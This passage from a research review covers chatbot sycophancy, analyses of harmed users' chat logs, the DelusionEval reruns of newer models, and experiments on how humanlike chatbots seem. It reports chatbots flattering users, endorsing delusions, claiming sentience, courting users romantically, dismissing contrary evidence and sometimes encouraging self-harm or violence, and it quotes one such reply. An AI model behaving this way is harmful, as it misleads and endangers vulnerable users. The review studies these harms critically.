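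When participants were given randomly chosen even numbers, 29.5% found the rule. When GPT-5.1 chose its own sequences, only 5.9% did, although participants' confidence rose. A version instructed to praise the user did somewhat better, at 11.8%, so open flattery was not the main problem. Choosing a fitting example may not count as sycophancy, since a patient teacher might do the same, but it affects the user much as agreement does.

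### What users reward

If people like sycophantic replies, training on their ratings will favor such replies. Cheng and colleagues found that participants rated sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more inclined to use the chatbot again.

Later experiments suggest that this preference has a limit. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini four personas and tested how well each kept to correct answers while a simulated user argued with it. The persona told to put accuracy before agreement scored 81.9%, the model without special instructions 59.6%, and a strongly sycophantic persona 8.7%. Nearly 400 people then discussed policy questions or revised emails with one of the four. They rated the accurate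 persona as less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others, despite its instructions to be respectful. But they didn't rate the sycophantic personas any higher than the plain model.

So a company that follows its users' ratings may have little reason to add more flattery, but good reason to keep what is already there. The accurate persona had no detectable advantage in the quality of people's emails, which would make it harder to argue for inside a company. But each study had only about 50 people per persona, so a modest benefit could easily have gone undetected.

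### Whether warmth has to cost accuracy

Warmth can be useful. A correct answer does little good if the user stops reading because the chatbot is unpleasant. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) notes that many young people find it easier to discuss mental health with a chatbot than with a doctor or psychologist. A kind manner may be part of the reason, along with cost and privacy. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025), a theoretical paper, argues that even sycophantic praise can give emotional support in the short term, but predicts overconfidence and unhealthy attachment later.

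There is little direct evidence that warmth improves people's decisions. Talking to Conlon and Schwardmann's mildly flattering chatbot made people 0.12 standard deviations more accurate on questions with a correct answer, but the benefit seems to have come from the information the chatbot gave them. Conlon and Schwardmann looked for signs that flattery made criticism easier to accept and found none.

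The trade-off does not seem inevitable. Its size varied from almost nothing to 15 points on plain questions, and Llama-3.1-70B became both warmer and more accurate when it was instructed to be warm. It is also easy to write a reply that is kind and correct: "I'm sorry it's been such a hard week. The Earth is round, though." Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models associate warmth with giving way because people do. Friends often soften the truth in human writing, and human raters may reward models for doing the same. If so, retraining a model to sound like a close friend would also make it less likely to contradict users.

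The study's definition of warmth may have contributed to the errors. The instructions for rewriting the replies included empathy and an informal tone, but also "validating their feelings". A model could easily generalise from validating feelings to validating beliefs. The researchers did not train separate models on each element, so the study can't show whether friendliness without validation would have caused the same errors.

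If the data is the cause, better data should help. Ibrahim and colleagues propose training on examples of warm disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together, but they tested neither. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply endorses a false belief, just large enough to keep training from making such replies more common. In the example with the 55% preference, the penalty would be about 0.2, equal to the validating reply's advantage in reward.

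The penalty needs a program that can detect endorsement, and Shapira and colleagues expect any such program to make mistakes that the chatbot could learn to exploit. Endorsement would be especially hard to detect in emotional conversations. When the woman who later asked for a goodbye letter wrote that she saw no reason to go on, a good reply had to take her despair seriously without agreeing with her. A program that penalised all validation would make the chatbot colder toward her, while one that mistook agreement for sympathy would let the chatbot agree.

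## What the chat logs of harmed users show

People in the sycophancy experiments talked to a chatbot for a few minutes about a quarrel or a tax estimate, but other people have talked to one for months and come to believe that it was alive or had helped them find a way to see into the future. Researchers call this a delusional spiral, a long exchange in which a user's false beliefs and a chatbot's replies reinforce each other. News reports often call it "AI psychosis", although psychosis is a broader condition that can also involve hallucinations and disordered thought.

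The most detailed evidence comes from users' chat logs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot, or whose families did. Some answered a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for such people. One of the 19 died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

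### Nineteen users and 391,562 messages

Nine of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and nine involved the idea that the chatbot was sentient. Many began with something ordinary. One person wanted career advice and ended up planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another was writing a screenplay and fell in love with the chatbot after it wrote love letters in the voice of one of the characters. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, interviewed nine people about such experiences and heard similar accounts, in which users moved from practical tasks to emotional support or grand joint projects. The two studies share many participants, though, so the interviews are not independent confirmation.

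The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation had 14 messages, but the longest had 5,067. Two people account for almost half of the messages. Where the model is known, it was GPT-4o for 81% of messages, with GPT-5 a distant second.

Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no sign of delusions, which is why all 19 users in the study had them. They also had no comparison group of unharmed users, so their figures describe these conversations but can't show how much the conversations differ from ordinary ones.

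There were too many messages to label by hand, so the researchers defined 28 behaviours, or codes, and had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, apply them. For each code, the model read a message along with the three before it and scored from 0 to 10 how well the message matched. A message counted as showing the behaviour if it scored at least 7, or at least 9 for some codes.

To check the labels, three people judged each of 560 messages, 20 per code. The model agreed with the majority 77.9% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.566. A similar measure of agreement among the human raters was 0.613, so some of the disagreement reflects how hard the judgements are. The model seldom missed a behaviour that people saw, but it labelled many behaviours that the majority did not, who confirmed only 183 of the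 299 labels it assigned in the check.

The false alarms affect some results much more than others. The shares below are averages over the 19 users:

| Behaviour | Share of that side's messages | Labels that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot affirms or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot ascribes grand significance to the user or the chat | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
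| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |
| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |

The figure for claims of sentience looks reliable, but the one for grand significance looks doubtful. If only 4 in 13 of the grand significance labels were right throughout the logs, the true share would be nearer 12%. Moore and colleagues suspect that the human raters made some of the errors on this code, but 13 labels are too few to settle the question.

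The paper gives two figures for the share of chatbot messages that were sycophantic, a category that combines several codes. The introduction puts it at more than 80%, and a figure caption puts it at more than 70%. A later summary by Moore and colleagues uses the lower figure, which is the safer one to cite. The paper also gives two counts of the users who expressed romantic interest in the chatbot, all 19 in one passage and 15 in another. According to its table of counts, 15 users had at least five such messages. A single labelled message is weak evidence because the labelling produces false alarms.

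### Replies to suicidal and violent thoughts

Two of the researchers read every user message that the model labelled as suicidal or violent and kept 69 suicidal and 82 violent ones. They then looked at what the chatbot wrote soon afterwards. After suicidal messages, it acknowledged the user's feelings in 66.2% of cases and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%. It encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%.

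The results for violence were worse. The chatbot discouraged it in 16.7% of cases and encouraged or assisted it in 33.3%. One passage of the paper gives 17% for encouragement, but this is probably the discouragement rate misplaced, since the figure and the later summary both give 33.3%.

The figure of a third is uncertain, however. The researchers checked the users' messages by hand but relied on the model to label the replies. In the validation sample, human raters confirmed only 3 of 10 labels for encouraging violence and 3 of 10 for encouraging self-harm. The raters agreed closely with each other about violence, so the mistakes were probably the model's. Replies to an openly violent message may be easier to label correctly, but the true rate could still be well below a third. The cases also come from very few people, with only two users writing five or more violent messages and only three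 writing five or more suicidal ones.

A single case can be alarming even if we don't know how common such cases are. One man believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and wrote that he would find a way to kill the people responsible. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and then, if he still wanted to "burn them", do it with her beside him.

### Romance and the length of conversations

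Moore and colleagues also report that conversations continued more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest, from either side, as after other messages. They continued more than 50% longer when the chatbot claimed to be sentient. The calculation can't show whether romance keeps people talking.

For each code, they fitted this equation to the messages:

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if the behaviour is present, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (fraction of the conversation completed)

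The second coefficient, β₁, measures how much longer the rest of the conversation is when the behaviour is present, at the same relative position. At a given relative position, the number of messages remaining depends only on the total length. Halfway through a conversation of 100 messages, 50 remain, and halfway through one of 200, 100 remain. So the result means that romantic messages occur in conversations about twice as long as the others. Romance may have prolonged these conversations, or it may need a long conversation to develop. The users who fell in love may also have been the ones who wrote long conversations anyway, since the equation doesn't adjust for differences between users. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that these topics could either promote heavy use or result from it.

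Another analysis found that after a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot expressed it too within three messages were 7.4 times the usual odds, and the odds that it claimed sentience were 3.9 times as high. At least in the short run, the chatbot tended to go along with romance instead of declining it. One participant began by writing fiction, where this would be harmless, but ended up believing that the chatbot was a sentient version of a character.

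### Newer models in the same conversations

Most of these logs are conversations with GPT-4o, which is no longer a current model. In *DelusionEval*, published in August 2026, Moore and colleagues tested how newer models would reply in the same situations. They selected 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages from the logs of 18 of the users. They gave each model the real conversation up to one of the user's messages, and GPT-5.1 judged the model's reply. They then discarded that reply and gave the model the real conversation up to the user's next message, including the original chatbot's reply.

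These are some of the results, as percentages of replies:

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Claims sentience | Expresses romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5 | 18.1 | 35.2 | 16.6 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 45.4 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 13.9 | 21.1 | 70.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9 | 24.2 | 10.7 | 52.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 27.3 | 31.1 | 47.4 |
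| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8 | 56.3 | 58.2 | 25.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 50.2 | 59.2 | 37.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 66.2 | 71.9 | 37.4 |

The researchers chose excerpts that showed the behaviour in question, so the excerpts differ from column to column. The percentages therefore describe hard cases and don't measure how often a model behaves this way in general.

The combined rate of four delusional behaviours fell from 50.3% in OpenAI's GPT-4o to 15.6% in GPT-5.4. Most of what remained in GPT-5.4 was talk of awakening and consciousness, which appeared in 41.1% of its replies to the relevant excerpts. GPT-5.4 hardly ever endorsed a delusion outright.

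Newer or larger models were not always better, though. GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo on three of the four behaviours in the table. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed romantic interest almost three times as often as the smaller Haiku 4.5, and discouraged self-harm slightly less often. A model can do well on one measure and badly on another. The small Qwen3.5-9B had the lowest sycophancy rate of the models tested (9.9%), but it discouraged harm to the user or others in only 5.0% of the replies where it should have. All of these companies have since released newer models.

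The original chatbots showed delusional behaviour in 86.2% of the selected replies, compared with 50.3% for GPT-4o in the rerun. This gap is not evidence that GPT-4o had improved, because the researchers picked the excerpts for their bad replies, and a second attempt from the same model will often be less bad by chance. The rerun also used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which predates the sycophantic update of April 2025, without ChatGPT's memory or system prompt. The rerun is the fair baseline for newer models, because comparing them with the original logs would exaggerate their progress.

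### What replaying a conversation can and cannot isolate

A replay keeps the user's messages fixed, so the researchers can change one thing at a time. In the most important test, they added more of the earlier conversation before the same excerpts. GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time with the excerpt alone and 41.1% of the time with 350 earlier messages added. Each extra 100 messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and the rate of romantic or friendly attachment by about 6. The extra messages had no clear effect on sycophancy or assistance with harm.

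If every excerpt appears both with and without the earlier messages, any consistent change must come from those messages. In ordinary logs, nobody can isolate the effect of the earlier messages, because a user who is 400 messages into a conversation at four in the morning may just be in a worse state than one who has just started.

However, the researchers dropped excerpts with fewer than 350 earlier messages from the longer condition but kept them in the baseline, so the rise from 30.0% to 41.1% may partly reflect which excerpts were left. They repeated the analysis with the same excerpts in every condition for delusional replies and for discouraging violence, but did not report doing so for self-harm. The self-harm result also comes from only 40 excerpts from six people.

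A more fundamental limit of replay is that a different reply might have changed what the user wrote next. This limit also applied when Lu and colleagues replayed conversations with activation capping. Suppose a user claims to have invented a way to travel faster than light, the original chatbot compares him to Einstein, and he replies with plans to resign from his job. If GPT-5.4 had pointed out the error in his physics instead, he might have dropped the idea, argued, or taken it to another chatbot. The replay can't show what he would have done, because it continues with his message about resigning, which he wrote in response to the original chatbot's praise.

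DelusionEval measures how often a model gives a bad reply at a given point in a conversation, but it cannot measure how much harm a better reply would have prevented. It may also make a model look worse than it would be in use, because a model that had corrected the user at the start might never have reached the later messages, where the context is full of another model's flattery. It could also make a product look better than it is, because a real chatbot may carry the user's theories from one conversation to the next in its memory.

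### How many people are affected

Logs volunteered by nineteen people cannot show how common such spirals are. The best available figures come from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 that in a given week, 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations that include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and another 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

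*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million. With that many users, these small percentages would mean about 490,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and about 1.05 million in each of the other groups, with some people in more than one group.

OpenAI cautions that such rare events are difficult to measure. Its detection system, like any classifier, raises some false alarms, and when a condition is rare, even a few can outnumber the real cases. For example, if 3 users in 10,000 showed signs of psychosis or mania, and the system flagged all 3 plus 4 others by mistake, OpenAI would report 0.07% when the true figure was 0.03%. The system may also miss people, so the true figure could instead be higher than the reported one.

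More importantly, the estimate counts people who show signs of illness, whatever the cause. Any service with hundreds of millions of users will have some who are psychotic or suicidal, even if every reply is perfect. The estimate doesn't include what ChatGPT replied or whether the person got better or worse. The logs do, but only for people who already believed they had been harmed. Nobody outside the company can connect the estimate to the logs without a random sample of the conversations behind OpenAI's 0.07%.

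*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026) searched the records of a large American health provider for patients whose psychosis had apparently worsened through talking to a chatbot. It estimated the prevalence at 0.013%, counting only people with a recorded diagnosis of psychosis. The study describes this as converging with OpenAI's figures, but it's hard to see why they should match, since OpenAI counted worrying messages from anyone rather than diagnosed cases linked to a chatbot. The records also miss patients whose doctors did not ask about chatbots.

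Most of the people in those records were having their first episode of psychosis. Many of the cases occurred after the release of GPT-4o. That model's known sycophancy may have contributed, but more people were also using chatbots by then, and doctors had probably become more likely to ask about them. The study acknowledges that it cannot show causation.

### Clinical cases

Individual case reports give more detail and show that several causes can be present at once. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradicted medical advice. The doctors attributed the episode itself to drugs, but the chatbot may have made it worse or harder to treat.

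*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at a London emergency department with delusions of grandeur and voices in her head. Her parents had found thousands of messages she had exchanged with a chatbot over three months. The chatbot had assured her that a boy or girl she liked returned her feelings, and when she asked about past lives, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever, was confused, and had not been sleeping at all. Her delusions resemble the chat, but a physical illness or a week without sleep could have caused the confusion even without the chatbot.

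Larger collections are still scarce. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have been harmful. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) found seven articles on AI psychosis. Six were conceptual, and the seventh tested chatbots on invented cases.

### The proposed feedback loop

Dohnány and colleagues explain the spirals as a feedback loop. A user mentions a suspicion, for example that coworkers are plotting against them. The chatbot, which has learned to be agreeable, treats it as reasonable. The user takes the reply as the opinion of a knowledgeable outsider, becomes more certain, and writes back with more conviction. That message becomes part of the context and makes an even more supportive reply likely. They compare this to *folie à deux*, a psychiatric term for two people who share a delusion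 and reinforce it in each other.

On this account, isolated people are at greater risk because fewer people contradict them, and people with psychosis are at greater risk because they tend to reach firm conclusions from little evidence. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose a similar mechanism, in which a user's vulnerabilities combine with the chatbot's sycophancy and invented facts. Computer simulations have produced such loops. In one described by The Decoder, half of the simulated users became almost certain of a falsehood when the chatbot always flattered them. However, the designers of such simulations decide how the simulated users form beliefs.

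Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for the loop in the logs of the same 19 people. They labelled every message as endorsing a delusion or not, and modelled how each label depends on the earlier ones. For the user's messages, the model is roughly:

log-odds of a delusional message = baseline + influence of the user's own earlier delusional messages + influence of the chatbot's

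Log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the message is delusional. A matching equation for the chatbot's messages brings the number of influences to four. Each delusional message adds to an influence, which then fades by a fixed proportion every turn.

The user's effect on the chatbot was the strongest at first but faded fastest, with only about 22% of it carrying over from each turn to the next. The chatbot's effect on its own later replies started much weaker, but about 76% carried over. If the chatbot endorsed the delusion in every reply, the effects would add up to about 4.2 times that of a single reply (1 + 0.76 + 0.76² + …). The user's effect on the chatbot could build up to only about 1.3 times its initial size. Averaged over the logs, the chatbot's influence on itself was the largest of the four and roughly tripled the odds of a delusional reply. This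 fits the laboratory evidence that models imitate their own earlier replies. The chatbot's influence on the user was smaller. It raised the odds of a delusional message from the user by a little under half, about as much as the user's own earlier messages did.

When Mehta and colleagues removed the chatbot's influence on the user from their statistical model, the model fitted the logs far worse. The test statistic was 2,988, where chance alone would give about 3. So the chatbot's messages help predict the user's next messages, beyond what the user's own earlier messages predict. The feedback loop requires this, but the result doesn't prove that the loop exists, as Mehta and colleagues acknowledge.

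One problem is that the labels capture only what users write, and a user can hold a delusion without stating it. For example, a user who is already convinced that he has special powers might type only "go on", which contains no delusion. If the chatbot then elaborates on his powers and he agrees enthusiastically, the chatbot's delusional message comes before his in the data, although his belief never changed. The labelling could add to this effect, because the model that labelled each message was also given the three before it, and might label an ambiguous user message as delusional when the chatbot's last reply was delusional.

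### Whether chatbots cause delusions or reveal them

Sceptics argue that most of these users were already ill or becoming ill, and that the chatbot only supplied the subject matter. Mehta and colleagues note that radio and television have long shaped what people have delusions about without necessarily causing them. A 1919 psychiatric paper described patients who believed an "influencing machine" controlled them. Mania can make someone sleepless, talkative and full of grand ideas. A person in that state would send thousands of messages to any partner who kept answering, and the log would then be a record of the illness.

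The 19 logs give this view some support. In 15 of them, the model labelled at least five messages as reports by the user of a mental disorder. This evidence is weaker than it appears because the label included self-diagnoses and conditions such as ADHD, and when people checked the labels, they confirmed only 6 of 10. Moore and colleagues had no medical records, so they could not tell who had been ill before the conversations began.

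Other details are harder to explain if the chatbot merely reflected the user. On average, chatbots endorsed delusions in nearly twice as large a share of their messages as users did. One user's belief that they could see the future grew out of the chatbot's mistaken explanation of physics. Another user showed the chatbot articles, and accounts from people they knew, that contradicted the belief that it was sentient. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger for having discovered something hidden, which a diary or a television could not have done. But direct contradiction often fails to shift a delusion, so an honest reply might not have helped much.

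Part of the disagreement comes from the word "cause", which can mean starting a delusion, strengthening it or making it last. Many people hold odd beliefs without being ill. Clinicians become concerned when a belief preoccupies someone, is held with great conviction and causes distress. A chatbot that can discuss the belief at any hour, for as long as the person wants, could plausibly increase preoccupation and conviction, even if the belief began elsewhere. The logs and case reports fit this possibility better than the idea that chatbots make healthy people psychotic, for which there is very little evidence. *The Parallel Consultation* (2026), a review of the psychiatric literature, concludes that existing reports cannot establish even that chatbots worsen psychosis.

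An experiment to test whether chatbots contribute to delusions would have to encourage delusions in vulnerable people, which would be unethical. Researchers could instead follow patients over time and compare their dated chat logs with when their symptoms appeared. If people with similar histories did worse when their chatbot was more sycophantic, it would be hard to argue that chatbots only reveal an existing illness.

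## Experiments on what makes people see a chatbot as humanlike

About a fifth of the chatbot messages in the harmed users' logs claimed or implied that the chatbot was sentient. The logs can't show whether those claims convinced anyone, because users who already believed the chatbot was sentient would have prompted it to make such claims. Experiments can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to versions of a chatbot that differ in, say, whether it has a voice, and then comparing how humanlike people find each version.

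### Humanlike behaviour in chatbots' replies

*Multi-Turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) introduced AnthroBench, a test that covers 14 humanlike behaviours. In some, the chatbot describes itself as if it had a body, a past or feelings. In others, it builds a relationship with the user, for example by showing empathy.

A language model played the user and opened with a casual question or remark, such as asking what the chatbot had enjoyed as a child. Each chatbot had 960 conversations of five replies each. Three other models judged the replies, and most behaviours counted as present if at least two judges found them. The four chatbots tested, all from 2024 (Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large), behaved much alike. Only two behaviours, validating the user and using pronouns such as "I", occurred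 in more than half of every model's replies. Humanlike behaviour was most common when the simulated user wanted friendship or life coaching.

For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening reply. This is a good reason to test chatbots with more than one message, but it is not evidence that they grow more humanlike as they talk, because the same result could occur if they did not change at all. If a behaviour has the same chance, q, of occurring in each of the five replies, then among the conversations that contain it, the share in which it first occurs in the opening reply is q / (1 − (1 − q)⁵). With q at 10%, that share is 24%, so 76% of first appearances come later. The opening reply accounts for most of them only if q is above about 48%.

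Ibrahim and colleagues also found that a model was more likely to give a humanlike reply after it had already given one. The model may have been imitating its earlier replies, or some conversations may have prompted such replies throughout.

In an experiment on whether these behaviours affect real people, 1,101 adults talked to Gemini 1.5 Pro for 10 to 20 minutes. One group used a version instructed to show the behaviours often, and the other used a version instructed to show them rarely. On a five-point scale of how humanlike the chatbot seemed, the first version scored 4.0 and the second 3.25. A randomly chosen person from the first group would have given a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the second about 71% of the time (counting ties as half). The first group also described the chatbot in more human terms when they wrote about it afterwards.

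These behaviours make people see a chatbot as more humanlike. But the instructions changed many behaviours at once, so the experiment can't show whether the empathy, the pronouns or the claims of a childhood made the difference. Even the restrained version scored above the midpoint of the scale.

### Newer models and more personal conversations

Those four models are out of date. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that were free to use in April 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. The simulated users, such as a recently widowed retiree called Ray, started with ordinary talk and, over up to 12 exchanges, increasingly treated the chatbot as a person, a loved one or a replacement for other people. A judge model scored each reply from 0 (keeping a boundary) to 3 (actively encouraging the user).

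The average scores ranged from 0.14 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.99 for an older, fast version of Grok. In one conversation, Gemini 3 Flash told Ray that, from its perspective, he was never gone. Models from the same company mostly scored close together regardless of size, which suggests that post-training matters more. The four models in AnthroBench were much more alike, but the simulated users in that test were not pushing for a relationship, so the difference between the two tests is not evidence that companies' models have become less alike.

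The ranking of the models is more reliable than their scores. The main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, and a second judge, GPT-5.2, ranked the eight models almost identically. But Claude Sonnet 4 gave 52% of replies a score of 0, while GPT-5.2 gave only 9% a 0. The highest average score was 7.1 times the lowest according to Claude Sonnet 4 and only 2.4 times according to GPT-5.2. The judges also disagreed about whether the two Claude models gave way at all when the user pressed them.

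A chatbot's manner also depends on what the user has already confided. *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) compared replies to equally personal messages that followed different conversations, using the AnthroBench behaviours and two other sets of measures. This is close to the test needed to separate gradual drift from a response to the latest message. The replies differed, especially in whether the model accepted or challenged the user's view. The total amount of deep disclosure seemed to matter more than its order or its single most vulnerable moment. Most of the differences were smaller but still detectable after the user returned to shallow topics for four turns. So even if the latest message has the largest effect, as Lu and colleagues concluded, earlier disclosures can still influence the reply.

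### What users notice

AnthroBench takes its list of behaviours from earlier research, and users may judge how humanlike a chatbot is by other things. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 3,500 people in ten countries. In the first, 1,100 people talked to GPT-4o for about four minutes in their own language about everyday subjects such as food. Although they knew it was a chatbot, almost 68% rated it as somewhat or completely humanlike, and 75% rated it as conscious.

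The researchers also asked people to say in their own words what made the chatbot seem human or not. About 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24% how well the chatbot understood their point of view, and 23% how fast it replied. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. People may have got the idea of consciousness from the questionnaire, or they may have meant something weaker by the word, such as being attentive.

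These percentages are rough because Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the answers into categories, and two human coders agreed only weakly on a sample of them (an average kappa of 0.28). Still, sorting errors could hardly explain the gap between 32% and 0.5%. Some people who mentioned a feature might also have meant that it made the chatbot seem less human, for example because it answered too fast. And people do not always know what influenced them, so their answers are more useful for suggesting experiments than for proving what works.

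Impressions varied by country and age. The average rating was 3.98 out of 5 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, but 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Ratings rose with age until about 50 and then declined. They did not differ significantly between men and women or between heavy and light users of AI.

### A two-by-two experiment in six countries

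In the second experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues recruited 400 people in each of six countries (Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States). They changed GPT-4o's instructions and appearance to vary how humanlike the chatbot's design was and how sociable it was. The humanlike design had a name such as Alex, a human emoji, informal language, and replies that varied in length and speed. The machine-like design had a robot emoji and a uniform, neutral style. The sociable chatbot was warm, asked follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style, while the less sociable one kept to facts and the task.

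Combining the two sets gives four versions, which is why researchers call this a 2×2 design. It can show what each set does alone and whether the two do more together. These are the increases in the five-point "humanlike" rating, compared with the version that was machine-like and factual:

| | Factual conversation | Sociable conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-like design | baseline | +0.18 |
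| Humanlike design | +0.20 | +0.39 |

The combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, so each set of features seems to work independently of the other. The changes did not make the chatbot seem significantly more intelligent, competent or conscious.

People also sent about a quarter of a standard deviation more messages to the version with both sets of humanlike features. They may not have enjoyed it more, since a chatbot that asks follow-up questions will probably get more answers. This version also wrote longer messages, which may have led people to write more in return.

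To measure trust, the researchers used a game with a small cash bonus. Each person received 100 points and chose how many to send to the chatbot. The amount sent tripled, and the chatbot decided how much to return. People sent almost the same amount to the most and least humanlike versions, and the sample was large enough to rule out a difference of more than 0.2 standard deviations. Self-reported trust in the survey did not rise significantly overall either.

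Participants learned that the chatbot aimed to maximise its own points, so the game measures how far they trusted it to share. This differs from trusting its information, since a person could believe everything a chatbot said about cooking and still send it very little.

The country differences are much less certain than the pooled results. According to the paper's abstract, humanlike design increased anthropomorphism in all six countries, but the increase in the "humanlike" rating was statistically significant only in Brazil, Germany and the United States. Each version had only about 100 users per country. Judging from the pooled figures, if the true effect were 0.39 everywhere, samples of that size would give a significant result about 60% of the time, or in three or four of the six countries. This pattern could therefore have appeared even if people in all six countries had reacted the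 same way.

The same caution applies to trust. In Brazil, humanlike features increased self-reported trust and made people more likely to see the chatbot as a friend. In Japan, the humanlike design without the sociable manner reduced both. These findings come from 108 tests (six outcomes, three versions and six countries), about five of which would be significant by chance alone. The Brazilian results are harder to dismiss because several measures point the same way, but those measures are not independent, since people who like a chatbot also tend to trust it. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues describe the country results as exploratory.

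In both experiments, participants chatted with the chatbot by text for a few minutes about harmless subjects, and its instructions kept it from claiming to have a body or emotions. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues acknowledge that people may react differently when they want medical advice or support in a crisis. The results therefore provide little evidence about people who confide in a companion chatbot that claims to love them.

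### Voice and the word "I"

That experiment varied features in bundles, so it is hard to tell what any single one does. Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024), in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, tested two simple cues separately. They had 2,165 American adults put 20 set questions to a pretend chatbot about medicines, health, careers, travel and cooking. Its answers were scripted, so everyone received the same information. Some people only read the answers, while others also heard a computer-generated voice. The answers began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

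The voice made the chatbot seem more humanlike, though by less than one point on a scale that goes up to 25. It also made the answers seem more accurate, even though the on-screen text was the same. This effect was weaker for questions about medicines and careers. Neither the voice nor the pronoun changed how trustworthy people found the system overall or had a general effect on whether they would check its answers elsewhere.

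Using "I" did not make the chatbot seem more humanlike, but it made answers about medicines seem more accurate and answers about careers seem less accurate. Cohn and colleagues speculate that "I" suggests expertise about medicines but personal opinion about careers. This was a weak test of first-person language because the pronoun appeared only in an opening phrase that people saw 20 times and could easily ignore. The experiment also did not test statements like "I understand how you feel," in which a chatbot uses "I" to claim something about itself.

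*Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from 1,530 American adults. The voice again made the chatbot seem more humanlike and its answers seem more accurate, while the chatbot's use of "I" had no general effect. People aged 18 to 26 found the system less humanlike and trusted it less than older people did, but the voice affected all generations similarly. The study's design closely matches the earlier one's, and their data may overlap, so it may not be an independent replication.

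### What people hear about the chatbot beforehand

A company also influences users through what it tells them about its product. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this by describing the same chatbot to different people as having caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives. Half the participants then talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3, an early large language model, and half to a version of ELIZA.

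According to MIT News, 88% of participants who were told that the chatbot was caring believed it, as did 79% of those told it had no motives. Of those told it was manipulative, only 44% believed it. People seem to accept a kind motive much more readily than a bad one, so warning labels may not work well. But the participants had just talked to the chatbot, and if it had been pleasant to them, it was reasonable to doubt the warning.

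Pataranutaporn and colleagues report that people who perceived a caring motive also rated the chatbot as more trustworthy, more empathetic and better at its task. This comparison is weaker than it appears because it groups people by what they believed rather than by what the researchers told them. Someone who already likes chatbots might ignore a warning, see kindness in the replies and give high ratings for everything. Random assignment does not remove such differences from this comparison.

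The descriptions also seem to have affected the conversations. Pataranutaporn told Scientific American that when people thought the chatbot was caring, they became more positive toward it and its replies became more positive in return. When people thought it was manipulative, both became more negative. This happened with GPT-3, which fits its replies to the conversation, so a user's expectations can help produce replies that seem to confirm them. It did not happen with ELIZA.

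The way a chatbot is described does not always change how people respond to it. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on sycophancy, telling people that a human had written the reply did not make it more persuasive. The chatbot's supposed motives may matter more than whether it is a machine, but no experiment has compared the two directly.

### Traits of simulated users

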